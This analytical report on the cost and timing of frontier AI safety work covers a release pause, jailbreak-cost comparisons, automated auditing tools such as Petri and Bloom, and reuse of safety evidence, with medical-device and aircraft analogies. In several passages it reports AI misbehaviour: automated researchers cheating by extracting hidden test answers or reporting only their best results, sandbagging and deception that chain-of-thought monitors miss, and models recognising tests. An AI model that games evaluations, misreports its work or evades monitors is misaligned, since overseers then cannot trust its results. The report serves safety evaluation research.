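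Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for an indefinite period, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. At the $10,000 per person per week assumed in the cost sheet, 100 people cost $52 million a year, more than twice the middle estimate for all the safety work on one release. Much of their work will presumably be reusable, so it won't all count as effort on any single model.

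The lost revenue could be larger than the payroll. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at $5.6 billion a month. If the next model added 10% to that, delaying its release by six weeks would cost about $770 million in sales.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had gone public on November 19, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that its shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is poor evidence about a single decision. Rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a new way to defeat encryption, and some buyers may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be very powerful. But the rise counts against the idea that shareholders automatically punish a company for waiting.

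The delay may matter less than it appears. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out. Another commenter separately pointed to Anthropic's other costly steps, such as the staff transfers, which are harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. Customers had received Fable 5.2 only three weeks before the announcement, so they may not notice the delay until well into 2027.

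Anthropic is also slowing down from a much faster pace. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of work produces what used to take twelve, so the delay gives up a lot of progress but still leaves Anthropic progressing faster than it was a year earlier.

Anthropic's record over the whole year is mixed. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but softened that language in February. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without Apollo's assessment that same month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it is to the company's near-term disadvantage.

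Outside testers may gain more from closer access to models than from the delay. Anthropic has now given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. If these arrangements last, the time testers get before launch will matter less, and outsiders will need to ask what the embedded testers can see and publish.

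### Different safeguards in the same market

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI compete for many of the same customers, but their models are not equally well protected. This suggests that the pace of the market alone does not decide how much safety work a company does.

In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI attacked one model from each company under identical conditions (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, built a program that recombined them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts. It was looking for "universal" jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking. It then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one with the same program.

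| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all areas tested; $24 for hacking alone |

The gap between Grok and the two strongest models is more than 200-fold. Lack of know-how probably isn't the cause, because FAR.AI says every weakness it found has a known defense that other developers publicly describe and use in their own products. FAR.AI credits the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment.

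The two best-protected models came from OpenAI, which was releasing a model about every eight weeks, and Anthropic, which was releasing them even more often. Google took almost eight months to replace Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that model's protections were broken for under $300. If anything, this is the opposite of what the squeeze argument implies, although Google was releasing its cheaper Flash models quickly and may have had its safety staff working on those.

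Four models are a small sample, and the dollar figures measure how well safeguards resist one set of attacks, not how much work developers put into them. Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from February, months before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so general progress may explain some of the gap. FAR.AI held back some attacks and cautions that a skilled attacker would find more ways past the safeguards.

Competition for researchers can also lead developers to do more safety work. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise such practices to fit in, which would exaggerate the effect. Amodei also acknowledges that commercial competition can drive companies to lower their standards. A developer short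 of skilled researchers may still decide that losing recruits over weak safeguards would be worse than losing sales to a late launch.

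## How far automation lowers the cost

Safety researchers are scarce and expensive, so developers increasingly use AI models to test other AI models. If the cost estimates for a single release are roughly right, this saves much more time than money, because it replaces staff hours with computing. People still have to do some steps, which limits how short testing can get. Automation also speeds up the development of new models, which could offset the time saved on testing.

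### One automated test, step by step

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for testing how models behave, and later handed it to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. A person starts by writing a "seed", a short description of something that worries them. The running example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* is a seed about a user who is near the start of a manic episode and doesn't realize it. It tests whether the model will go along with the user's destructive plans.

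A second model, the auditor, plays the user. It invents the user's circumstances, writes the background instructions for the tested model, and talks to it for up to 30 turns. If the tested model tries to use a tool, such as a search engine, the auditor makes up the result. If the tested model refuses to cooperate, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

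A third model, the judge, reads the whole transcript, including attempts the auditor abandoned. It scores 38 aspects of the conversation from 1 to 10 and cites the messages that support its scores. Petri has more than 170 seeds, and running them all typically takes a few hours, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

People then have to check that the test worked. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* recommends starting with the scores that rate the test itself, such as whether the auditor built a coherent scenario and whether the conversation got stuck in a loop. If one of these is poor, someone should read the transcript before trusting the other scores.

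Anthropic says Petri lets a researcher test a hypothesis about a model with only minutes of hands-on work. It automates steps that researchers used to do themselves: building a simulated environment, running the model in it, reading the transcripts and adding up the results. A person still chooses the hypothesis, designs the scenario and revises it.

Petri runs on Inspect, a free framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. According to UK AISI's *Running Evals*, Inspect can run many tests in parallel, recover from crashes, cap costs and end a test early. Without Inspect, each organization would need its own engineers to write and maintain that software.

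Meridian Labs calls the cost of a full run "non-trivial" but gives no figure. According to its *Running Audits*, the auditor usually uses the most tokens because it processes the full conversation history at every turn. If each conversation cost $15, running 181 seeds would cost about $2,700, and the 30,000 clean conversations needed to rule out a one-in-10,000 fault would cost $450,000. Automation removes most of the labor from each conversation, but the developer still pays for the computing.

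### How well the graders agree with people

Petri searches widely for troubling behavior, while its companion tool Bloom measures how often one known behavior occurs. A researcher describes the behavior, and AI models write scenarios, act them out with the tested model and grade the results. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) took a few days to create tests for four behaviors, including sabotage and self-preservation. They ran 300 conversations per behavior with each of 16 models, or 19,200 in all. Reading the transcripts would take one person 3,200 hours at ten minutes each.

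The grades are useful only if they match a careful person's judgment. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two graders rank the transcripts in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.75. Anthropic reports 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

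The Claude models had an advantage because the team refined the judging prompts by correcting Claude's mistakes. The sample was also only forty transcripts, so by the usual approximation the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. But Opus 4.1's scores matched people's best at the very high and very low ends, which matter most when testers want to know whether a behavior is present at all.

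The team also used instructions to give Claude models ten quirks, such as flattery, and tested whether Bloom could distinguish these models from normal ones. It did so for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and people who read the transcripts found that the normal model promoted itself about as much.

Bloom is less suitable for checking whether code works or a mathematical solution is correct, because the judge may not be able to tell. It also simulates the tools a model uses, so it can't show what the model would do when its actions have real consequences. Many tests of hacking ability therefore still need real software and a separate way of scoring success.

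### Tests that adapt to the model

A fixed test loses value as models improve. *AgenticEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used four AI agents to write new tests and make them harder. The first agent reads a regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, breaks it into rules and searches the web for examples of violations. The second writes several questions about each rule, including a plain one, a multiple-choice version and one disguised to get around the tested model's refusals. The third grades the answers, and the fourth studies where the model failed and plans harder questions for the next round.

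Over several rounds, GPT-5's rate of safe answers on the AI Act fell from 72.5% to 36.36% because the questions increasingly targeted the model's weaknesses. The lower figure is therefore a poor measure of how often GPT-5 misbehaves in ordinary use, although it suggests that the first round missed a lot.

AgenticEval's agents adapt their attacks to one model, so a developer has to run them again for the next. These runs are a fixed cost for each model, but mostly for computing rather than labor. The grading is harder to trust because Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the grader, which is older than GPT-5 and from the same developer.

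### Safety training by a model

Automated testing is already routine for models such as Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Developers may automate some safety post-training next.

Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model, that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods in 60 hours. The best method needed just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap between the early version's scores and perfect scores on the alignment tests. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%.

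These results don't yet show that 60 hours of automated work can replace a developer's safety training. The tests covered narrower problems than arise in real use, and Anthropic did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training. In related experiments on smaller models, Claude outscored 28 human safety researchers, but the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't test and revise their ideas.

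Automated researchers also need supervision. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from the project. Claude can cheat, for example, by extracting hidden test answers or reporting only its best results. A developer that used such researchers for every release would have to pay for the monitor and check that it worked.

### Savings in money and time

The middle estimate for a new flagship's safety work was $22.9 million, including $5.8 million for the developer's own staff and outside red-teamers. If automation halved that labor, the developer would save $2.9 million, or about 13% of the total. Computing accounted for another $15 million. If automated tests raised the computing bill by 20%, the extra $3 million would cancel the saving.

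Suppose a tool costs K to build and cuts the fixed cost per model from F to f. It pays for itself after

K / (F − f) models.

A $12 million tool that cuts the cost of safety work on each model from $23 million to $20 million pays for itself after four models. That takes 16 months if the developer releases a model every four months, and eight months if it releases one every two.

If the tool becomes obsolete after a year, the slower developer uses it on three models and loses $3 million, while the faster one uses it on six and gains $6 million. But tests often become obsolete because models improve, regardless of how much time has passed. A tool that works for only three models loses $3 million for either developer.

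For developers that adopt a free tool such as Petri or Inspect, K is mainly the cost of adapting it to their own systems. This helps the small company with $10 million in monthly revenue and $10 million in safety costs per model. If it spends $1 million adapting free tools and saves $2 million per model, it has a net saving of $1 million on the first release.

The saving in time follows a different formula. If a fraction a of the work runs k times faster, the fraction of the original time left is

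(1 − a) + a / k.

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The table applies it to 28 days of testing.

| Share of the work automated (a) | Days left if that share runs ten times faster | Days left if it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.4 | 14.0 |
| 80% | 7.8 | 5.6 |
| 95% | 4.1 | 1.4 |

With 80% of the work automated, testing takes about eight days, and speeding up the automated part cannot bring it below 5.6. Automating more of the work would help more. Going from 80% to 95% saves almost four days, while making the original 80% instantaneous saves just over two.

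Cutting testing from 28 days to eight is worth far more than the labor it saves. If each week of delay costs $35 million in revenue, those 20 days are worth about $100 million. The developer gains this only if testing was delaying the launch.

The formula assumes the amount of human work stays the same, but more automated testing can create more of it. If 2% of the 19,200 Bloom transcripts each needed 20 minutes of human review, that would take 128 hours. The formula also assumes the steps happen one after another, but experts can shorten the total time by starting work while the automated tests are still running.

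### What still needs people or time

Someone has to think of the dangers worth testing for. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that most of the team's time on new seeds goes into brainstorming possible behaviors and situations, with ideas from real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. A model can add to these ideas, but a person still has to judge which new dangers are plausible.

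Safety testing in biology also needs experts, who can judge whether a model's instructions would work or would fail at a step that a textbook leaves out. A laboratory trial can settle the question, but using AI to analyze cells doesn't make them grow faster. A trial that gives novices two weeks at a bench takes at least that long, plus the time to recruit them.

People also have to interpret the results. When the Petri team made its scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, which looked like better behavior. After reading the transcripts, researchers thought it more likely that some models had missed the opportunities for bad behavior because the team had hidden them too well.

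Experts may disagree even when they have the same evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey about how people used the model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Faster tests wouldn't have settled either disagreement.

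Finally, someone with the authority to delay a launch has to accept the remaining risk. This might take only an afternoon when the evidence is clear, but an executive responsible for 12 launches in nine months has less time to question the evidence for each one.

### Blind spots, shallow tests and scarce chips

An AI judge may overlook the same faults as the model it is judging, especially if one company trained both. In the Bloom comparison, Sonnet 4.5's scores correlated at 0.85 with Opus 4.1's and 0.75 with people's. With 40 transcripts, the difference could be chance, but shared habits would also produce it.

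Testers can catch more of the faults that a single automated judge would miss by using judges from different developers. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade every transcript, which gave 1,086 scores for each tested model. If each judge independently missed one fault in ten, all three would miss only one in 1,000. Their mistakes probably overlap because the models were trained on similar text, so the true figure should be between one in ten and one in 1,000. Testers can also keep old transcripts and have a better judge grade them later. They still need people to grade a sample, because that is the only check that doesn't rely on another model.

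Cheap automated tests might also displace slower, more thorough ones. A company with scores on 38 aspects of behavior may think it knows its model well, even if it ran each test too few times to catch the rare faults that concern Broadwater. Automation can help with this, because testers can easily set Petri to run each seed many times.

Human trials are more at risk of being cut because they remain expensive as other tests get cheaper. A manager may wonder why the company should pay $500,000 for a trial when an automated test costs $3,000. Anthropic still does this kind of work, such as the biology exercise for Fable 5.2.

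Unlike human review, automated testing uses chips that could serve customers or train the next model. This hardly matters for ordinary behavior tests. At $15 each, the 19,200 Bloom conversations would have cost $288,000, or about 0.1% of the $300 million that Anthropic might spend on safety computing in a quarter. Long hacking tasks and repeated training runs need much more computing. Even so, the cost of delay gives a developer good reason to find the chips, at least for tests it requires before launch.

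### Which side gains more

AI also speeds up the work that produces the next model. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic is improving its models roughly twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

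The estimate is uncertain. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up at Anthropic were closer to 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. It is at least consistent with Anthropic's own estimate of 1.5 or more, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier.

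If releases come s times as often, testing takes up no more of the interval between them as long as

(1 − a) + a / k ≤ 1 / s.

If releases become twice as frequent and automated work runs ten times faster, developers need to automate at least 56% of their testing to keep up. If releases become three times as frequent, they need to automate 74%. A developer that has automated 80% can keep up until releases come about 3.6 times as often. Even if the automated work took no time, that limit would rise only to five times as often. No developer seems to have published what share of its testing time it has automated.

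By this measure, testing could gain more than development has so far, because development has its own bottleneck. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of progress takes roughly a tenfold increase in what researchers can do. Progress depends on computing power for training as well as on better methods, so doubling its pace requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If finding better methods depends equally on labor and on computing power for experiments, labor must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises the estimate to about ten. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

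Researchers can sometimes work around a bottleneck. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, considered an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic and assumed that researchers had previously spent half their time coding. If they can make up for limited thinking time by writing more code and trying more ideas, they become about 2.8 times as productive (8^0.5). If nothing can substitute for the other half of their work, their productivity can at most double. Kwa notes that some colleagues disagree with his analysis. Safety testing seems closer to the second case, since running ten times as many automated conversations can't replace a laboratory result.

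Some bottlenecks may also ease faster than others. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year, which lets its researchers run more experiments. The supply of experienced biologists and safety evaluators can't grow nearly that fast. Better models may take over some of the experts' work, but developers would then rely on AI for the judgments that are hardest to check.

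METR measured progress, not the number of releases. A developer might keep its schedule and make each model a bigger improvement on the last, so testers would have more to examine in the same number of days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's assessment of Anthropic took more than 11 weeks, longer than Fable 5.1 remained the company's newest Fable model.

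Developers can influence whether safety work or model development gains more from automation, because the same models can do both. Safety work got about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in mid-July, so most of the automated labor presumably went to development. Doubling that share to 12% would reduce the computing for all other research by about one-sixteenth.

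## Reusing tests, training and evidence across models

A developer can also lower the fixed cost of each model by reusing work it did for earlier ones. Tests, software and training data transfer fairly easily, but conclusions are harder to transfer because a finding that a model was safe enough depends on what that model could do and on the safeguards around it. Reusing a conclusion can save weeks of expert work, though, so a developer in a hurry has the most reason to do it when it isn't justified.

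### What a developer can carry over

Test suites need the least adaptation. The developer keeps the questions, grading instructions and human experts' scores, and runs the new model on them. The new results may still be hard to compare with the old ones. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports that the company ran only 34 of the 40 tasks in a public hacking benchmark because it had trouble moving the rest to its own systems. The company had also fixed two of its nine simulated network attacks since testing an earlier model, so the old and new results for those two may not be comparable.

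Behavior specifications and training data also carry over, but after repeating the training a developer has to check what the new model learned, because a change elsewhere in training can undo behavior that earlier models learned. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 questions about charts after removing the images. When a question required an answer in a fixed format, the model answered anyway 88.8% of the time, up from 34.3% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI concluded that the model had put following instructions ahead of admitting that the image was missing.

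A developer that reuses a misuse classifier has to measure its false alarms and missed attacks again on the new model. Even if the classifier works as well as before, it may no longer be good enough. In an invented case, 10,000 people a month ask for help with an attack and the classifier misses 1% of them. If each of the 100 who get through has a one in 1,000 chance of success with the old model, the expected number of attacks is 0.1 a month. If the new model raises that chance to one in 100, the expected number rises to one a month, and the developer would have to cut the classifier's misses by 90% to bring it back down to 0.1. Anthropic faced this problem when it held back the releases that Johnson describes.

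A monitoring system watches a model in use, with software, rules for raising alerts and often a second model that reads the first one's chain of thought. A developer can keep the system when the model changes but has to measure again how much it catches, since a new model may reason more briefly or less openly. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.2 with 13 evaluations in 24 simulated settings. Overall, the monitor did somewhat worse than it had on GPT-5. It missed more sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, and the misses that OpenAI examined appeared to be genuine. OpenAI published these results in April 2026, more than four months after the model's launch. By then it had released GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4, according to Free Systems.

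A developer can also reuse a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating in advance which changes the argument covers, which ones require an update, and how long it stays valid. Its example of a validity period is two years, longer than Anthropic or OpenAI now keeps most models on sale. An argument can also expire while the model stays the same. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) points out that someone may discover a jailbreak, or the steps of an attack that don't involve AI may get easier.

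### What OpenAI repeated for GPT-5.2

OpenAI described its safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, even though it had apparently built the model on a new architecture. It carried over:

- the general design of its safeguards;
- its decision to treat the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, along with the safeguards it had built for GPT-5 at that level;
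- many of the tests, apparently including the expert scores it used for comparison.

It tested the new model again on:

- forbidden content in 11 categories, known jailbreaks, prompt injection, and harmful requests that combine text with images;
- made-up facts, health advice, deception, bias and performance in 14 languages;
- refusals to help with cyberattacks;
- dangerous abilities, with four tests in biology, three in hacking and four in AI research, plus more hacking tests by the security company Irregular;
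- scheming and sabotage, through Apollo.

Several results changed a lot even though the approach had not. OpenAI sells a fast version of the model, called Instant, and a version called Thinking that reasons before it answers.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to known jailbreaks (Instant) | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Safe answers to known jailbreaks (Thinking) | 95.9% | 97.5% |
| Safe answers to hard prompts about hate (Instant) | 89.7% | 80.2% |
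| Safe answers to hard prompts about mental health (Thinking) | 68.4% | 91.5% |
| Deception in real traffic (Thinking; lower is better) | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Deception in coding tests (Thinking; lower is better) | 17.6% | 25.6% |

GPT-5.2 Instant gave unsafe answers to 12.2% of the jailbreak prompts, about five times GPT-5.1's rate. OpenAI traced some of these failures to the automated grader and the rest to a real decline on requests about illicit activity, which it planned to investigate for future updates. A developer that reused GPT-5.1's score instead of testing the new model would have missed this decline.

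The drop in deception may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI got the 1.6% figure using monitors that read the model's chain of thought, and its April results suggest that such monitors can miss more with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5. Those results came from artificial tests and didn't compare GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop, if any, is due to monitors missing more deception.

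Rerunning the tests was probably a small part of the cost. Each success in Irregular's hacking challenges cost an average of $3.70 to $12.90 at GPT-5's customer prices, depending on which of the three groups the challenge belonged to. OpenAI likely saved far more by keeping its existing biology safeguards, and it reported no new campaign to break them when they were used with GPT-5.2.

### When a new model can inherit a conclusion

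The risk from a model rises with its dangerous abilities (c), its tendency to misbehave (p) and its exposure (u), meaning how many people use it and which tools it can reach. It falls as the safeguards get stronger (s). If a developer has judged the risk from model 1 acceptable, model 2 can inherit that judgment when

c₂ ≤ c₁, p₂ ≤ p₁, u₂ ≤ u₁ and s₂ ≥ s₁.

If any of these conditions fails, model 2 may still be safe enough, but the old evidence can't show that it is. The conditions also have to hold for each danger separately. A small, cheap model may have less knowledge of viruses than the flagship, but its refusals may be easier to bypass.

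GPT-5.2 came close to meeting the conditions on hacking. It scored eight percentage points above GPT-5.1 Thinking on the public benchmark but 11 points below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model OpenAI had released in November. It completed six of the nine simulated attacks, compared with seven for Codex-Max. A finding that Codex-Max was below the "High" threshold would therefore support the same finding for GPT-5.2. The comparison is weaker on exposure, because OpenAI put GPT-5.2 into ChatGPT, which presumably reaches many more people than OpenAI's coding tools.

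OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.2 could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it carried over a warning and treated the model as if it could. This precaution did not settle whether GPT-5's safeguards were still strong enough, which depends on how much better GPT-5.2 was at biology.

The tests could not precisely measure small differences between models. On a set of 156 questions about laboratory procedures, GPT-5.2 scored three points higher than GPT-5.1. A score near 40% on a test of that size has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the real difference could be zero or several times larger than three points. A developer that finds no clear difference between two models therefore can't conclude that they are equal.

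Comparing models is even harder when a fault is rare. A tester needs about 23,500 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one faulty answer in 1,000 to two in 1,000, at the usual 5% significance level. If the test stays the same, the developer can reuse the old model's answers, which halves the number of new answers needed.

When developers reuse evidence from an earlier model, they replace a full assessment with a comparison, which still requires testing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says such comparisons need regression tests (old tests rerun to see whether anything got worse), incident trends, and dated records that link results to earlier versions.

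### How small steps add up

Even accurate comparisons can mislead a developer that makes many of them in a row. A developer might fully test a model that can complete hacking tasks that take an expert one hour, then count each new model as similar if it can handle tasks no more than 30% longer than the previous model could. If each of the next seven models handles tasks 25% longer, every one qualifies as similar, but the seventh can complete tasks of almost five hours (1.25⁷ ≈ 4.8), and nobody has done a full assessment since the one-hour model. At OpenAI's recent pace of one release about every eight weeks, seven releases would take about a year.

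The developer can avoid this by comparing each model with the last one it fully tested. The second, fourth and sixth releases would then exceed the limit, with the second at 56% above the reference. If full testing costs $22.9 million and a lighter check costs $4.4 million, as in the cost sheet, testing the seven releases would cost about $86 million, compared with $160 million for full tests every time. Comparing each model only with the one before it would cost $31 million, so a company short of money or time would be tempted to do that.

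OpenAI's models showed a similar increase in hacking ability. In December 2025, the company judged that GPT-5.2 had no plausible chance of reaching the "High" level. It then described GPT-5.2-Codex, a version for programming, as having "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities", but still placed it below "High". By August 2026, it could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical", the level above "High". OpenAI noticed the change because it kept assessing this ability. A developer that had reused December's conclusion for each later release would have been badly wrong within eight months.

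### How tests wear out

Comparing models over time requires tests that can still tell them apart, and some tests lose that ability quickly. GPT-5.1 Instant resisted 57.5% of the attacks in one of OpenAI's prompt-injection tests. GPT-5.2 Instant, released four weeks later, resisted 99.7%. OpenAI had drawn the test from the same data it used for training, so the score is weak evidence of how the model handles attacks it has never seen, and later models have almost no room to improve on it.

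A safety test that models almost always pass can still detect a decline. If scores drop from 99% to 90%, something has gone wrong. In its card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI said it used its repeated deception tests mainly for this purpose. Developers can lose this benefit when they update a test. For example, OpenAI removed jailbreak prompts that all its models, including the old GPT-4o, consistently handled safely. The remaining prompts better distinguish good models from very good ones, but they can't reveal that a new model has started to fail at something easy.

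A score near the maximum is a more serious problem on tests of dangerous abilities. GPT-5.2 succeeded at 100% of Irregular's network attack challenges, so those challenges can no longer measure the limit of its ability. A developer needs harder ones to argue that a later model is still below a threshold.

Leaked questions can raise a model's score because the answers may be in its training data. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. OpenAI tries to prevent this in biology by using unpublished questions. For one test, scientists wrote down procedures from their own laboratories and changed several steps in any they had adapted from a publication. When a model can search the web during a test, OpenAI blocks certain sites, uses a classifier to flag possible cheating and has people review the flagged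 cases.

Safety training can also distort ability tests. On multiple-choice questions about making biological weapons, GPT-5.2 scored below earlier models because it refused to answer more of them. Counting every refusal as correct would raise its score to 83%, above the experts' consensus score of 80%. The model's true ability lies between its raw score and 83%, so a developer that compared only raw scores could wrongly conclude that the new model knew less. Testing a helpful-only version would give a better comparison.

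Reuse is hardest when models recognize tests, because a new model may behave better than the old one only because it spots more of the tests. Apollo found that GPT-5.2 might be more aware of being tested than some earlier OpenAI models, though it deceived people about as often as comparable models. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), researchers ran eight experiments on 37 open models. The signs of test awareness persisted after the researchers rewrote the prompts, but altering the models' internal activity could change those signs. They warn that safety scores can mislead unless testers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

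Developers can't predict this awareness from a model's size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no steady increase with size across 11 models from three families. In two of the families, larger models sometimes had a weaker internal signal of awareness. Two models could also notice tests equally often but react differently. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models' behavior varied with what they believed about the test, and that they were more likely to comply when they took a prompt for a test of their capabilities. Automated test writing can supply new scenarios, but developers must also run them on the old model before they can compare it with the new one.

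### Medical devices cleared by similarity

For decades, US regulators have let medical device makers rely on earlier products. Most devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one or more existing devices, known as predicates. According to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, this route doesn't require a new trial on people, and nearly all medical devices that use AI go through it.

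*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) examined 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared in this way between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 11.4% of them had been recalled in one of the two more serious recall classes. Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to have such a recall than devices whose predicates had no ongoing recalls (95% confidence interval, 2.8 to 15.8 points). Fewer than 1% of the devices cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls.

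Devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls, possibly because doctors and patients had had more time to discover the older products' faults. The newest predicate a device cited was 3.6 years old on average, whereas Claude Fable 5 had been on sale for only 84 days when Anthropic replaced it with Fable 5.1. Millions of users can find common faults in an AI model much faster than doctors find faults in an implant, but rare or well-hidden ones may still surface only after the next model has inherited them.

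A companion study, *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), found that devices based on a predicate with a Class I recall, the most serious kind, were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have one themselves (95% confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4). Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees* reports that only about a quarter of those predicates had been recalled before the FDA cleared the new device. A rule against citing recalled devices would therefore not have applied in most cases.

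These studies can't prove that reliance on predicates caused the recalls, since some types of device are riskier than others. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* puts the chance of a recall within nine years at 32.0% for devices that went through the FDA's strictest review, compared with 12.6% for 510(k) devices. The strictest review handles the most dangerous products, so its higher recall rate is hardly evidence that thorough review backfires. For the same reason, raw recall rates can't settle whether clearance by similarity is too lax.

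AI developers have two advantages over device makers. They can test a new model thousands of times without endangering a patient, and they can withdraw a faulty one within hours, whereas removing a faulty implant may require surgery.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

When a manufacturer changes an approved aircraft, US rules require it to assess only the changed parts and any parts the changes affect. Boeing used this process for the 737 MAX, which was derived from a plane certified in 1967. Two of the new planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

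The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review how it had certified the plane's flight controls. Their report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for certifying changed products. The process worked for individual changes but did not adequately cover their cumulative effects or how systems interacted.

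The review focused on MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. Boeing designed it for high-speed turns, then modified it for low-speed flight and made it much more aggressive. The design relied on data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft, and Boeing did not adequately check that they still applied. Boeing also assumed that pilots would immediately correct strong forces on the controls, but the crews in the two accidents did not.

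MCAS took its readings from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The sensor system was the same as on the previous 737, and none of the changes affected it, so the review of changes did not cover it. Both accidents appear to have involved an interaction between that system and MCAS. The FAA's later summary (2022) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers also examine the parts that affect a change.

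An AI developer could make the same mistake with an old permission system. Letting a model run programs without asking may be harmless when the model can do little with them, but it becomes dangerous when a more capable model is given the same permissions.

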